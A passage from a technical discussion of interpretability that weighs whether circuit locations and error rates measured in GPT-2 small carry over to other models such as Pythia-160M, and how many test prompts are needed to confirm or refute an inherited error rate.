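Such a map could save a tester the work of finding the circuits again, but it transfers only a mechanism's location, not its error rate. Transfer may also be less reliable for the later steps of a computation. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared the activations of different models and reports a similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.875 before the model settles on an answer and 0.274 afterward. It infers that findings about how models read their input should carry over to other models, but that findings about late reasoning circuits probably won't. This is more a prediction than a result, because similar activations don't guarantee similar mechanisms. But a check of class membership is most informative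 at the late stages.

The classes may also differ between models. A record for "recipient named first" in GPT-2 small has no obvious counterpart in Pythia-160M, where Franco and colleagues found that the same prompts group by wording.

So the old model's rates should not count as tests of the new one. We can use them to choose which groupings to try and what rates to expect, and a small test will show whether an expected rate is badly wrong. If mechanism 1 were still right 98% of the time in the new model, 40 random prompts would produce four or more errors less than 1% of the time. Confirming the old rate takes more prompts, because a new model that makes no errors on 40 prompts could still be failing on as many as 7% of such prompts.
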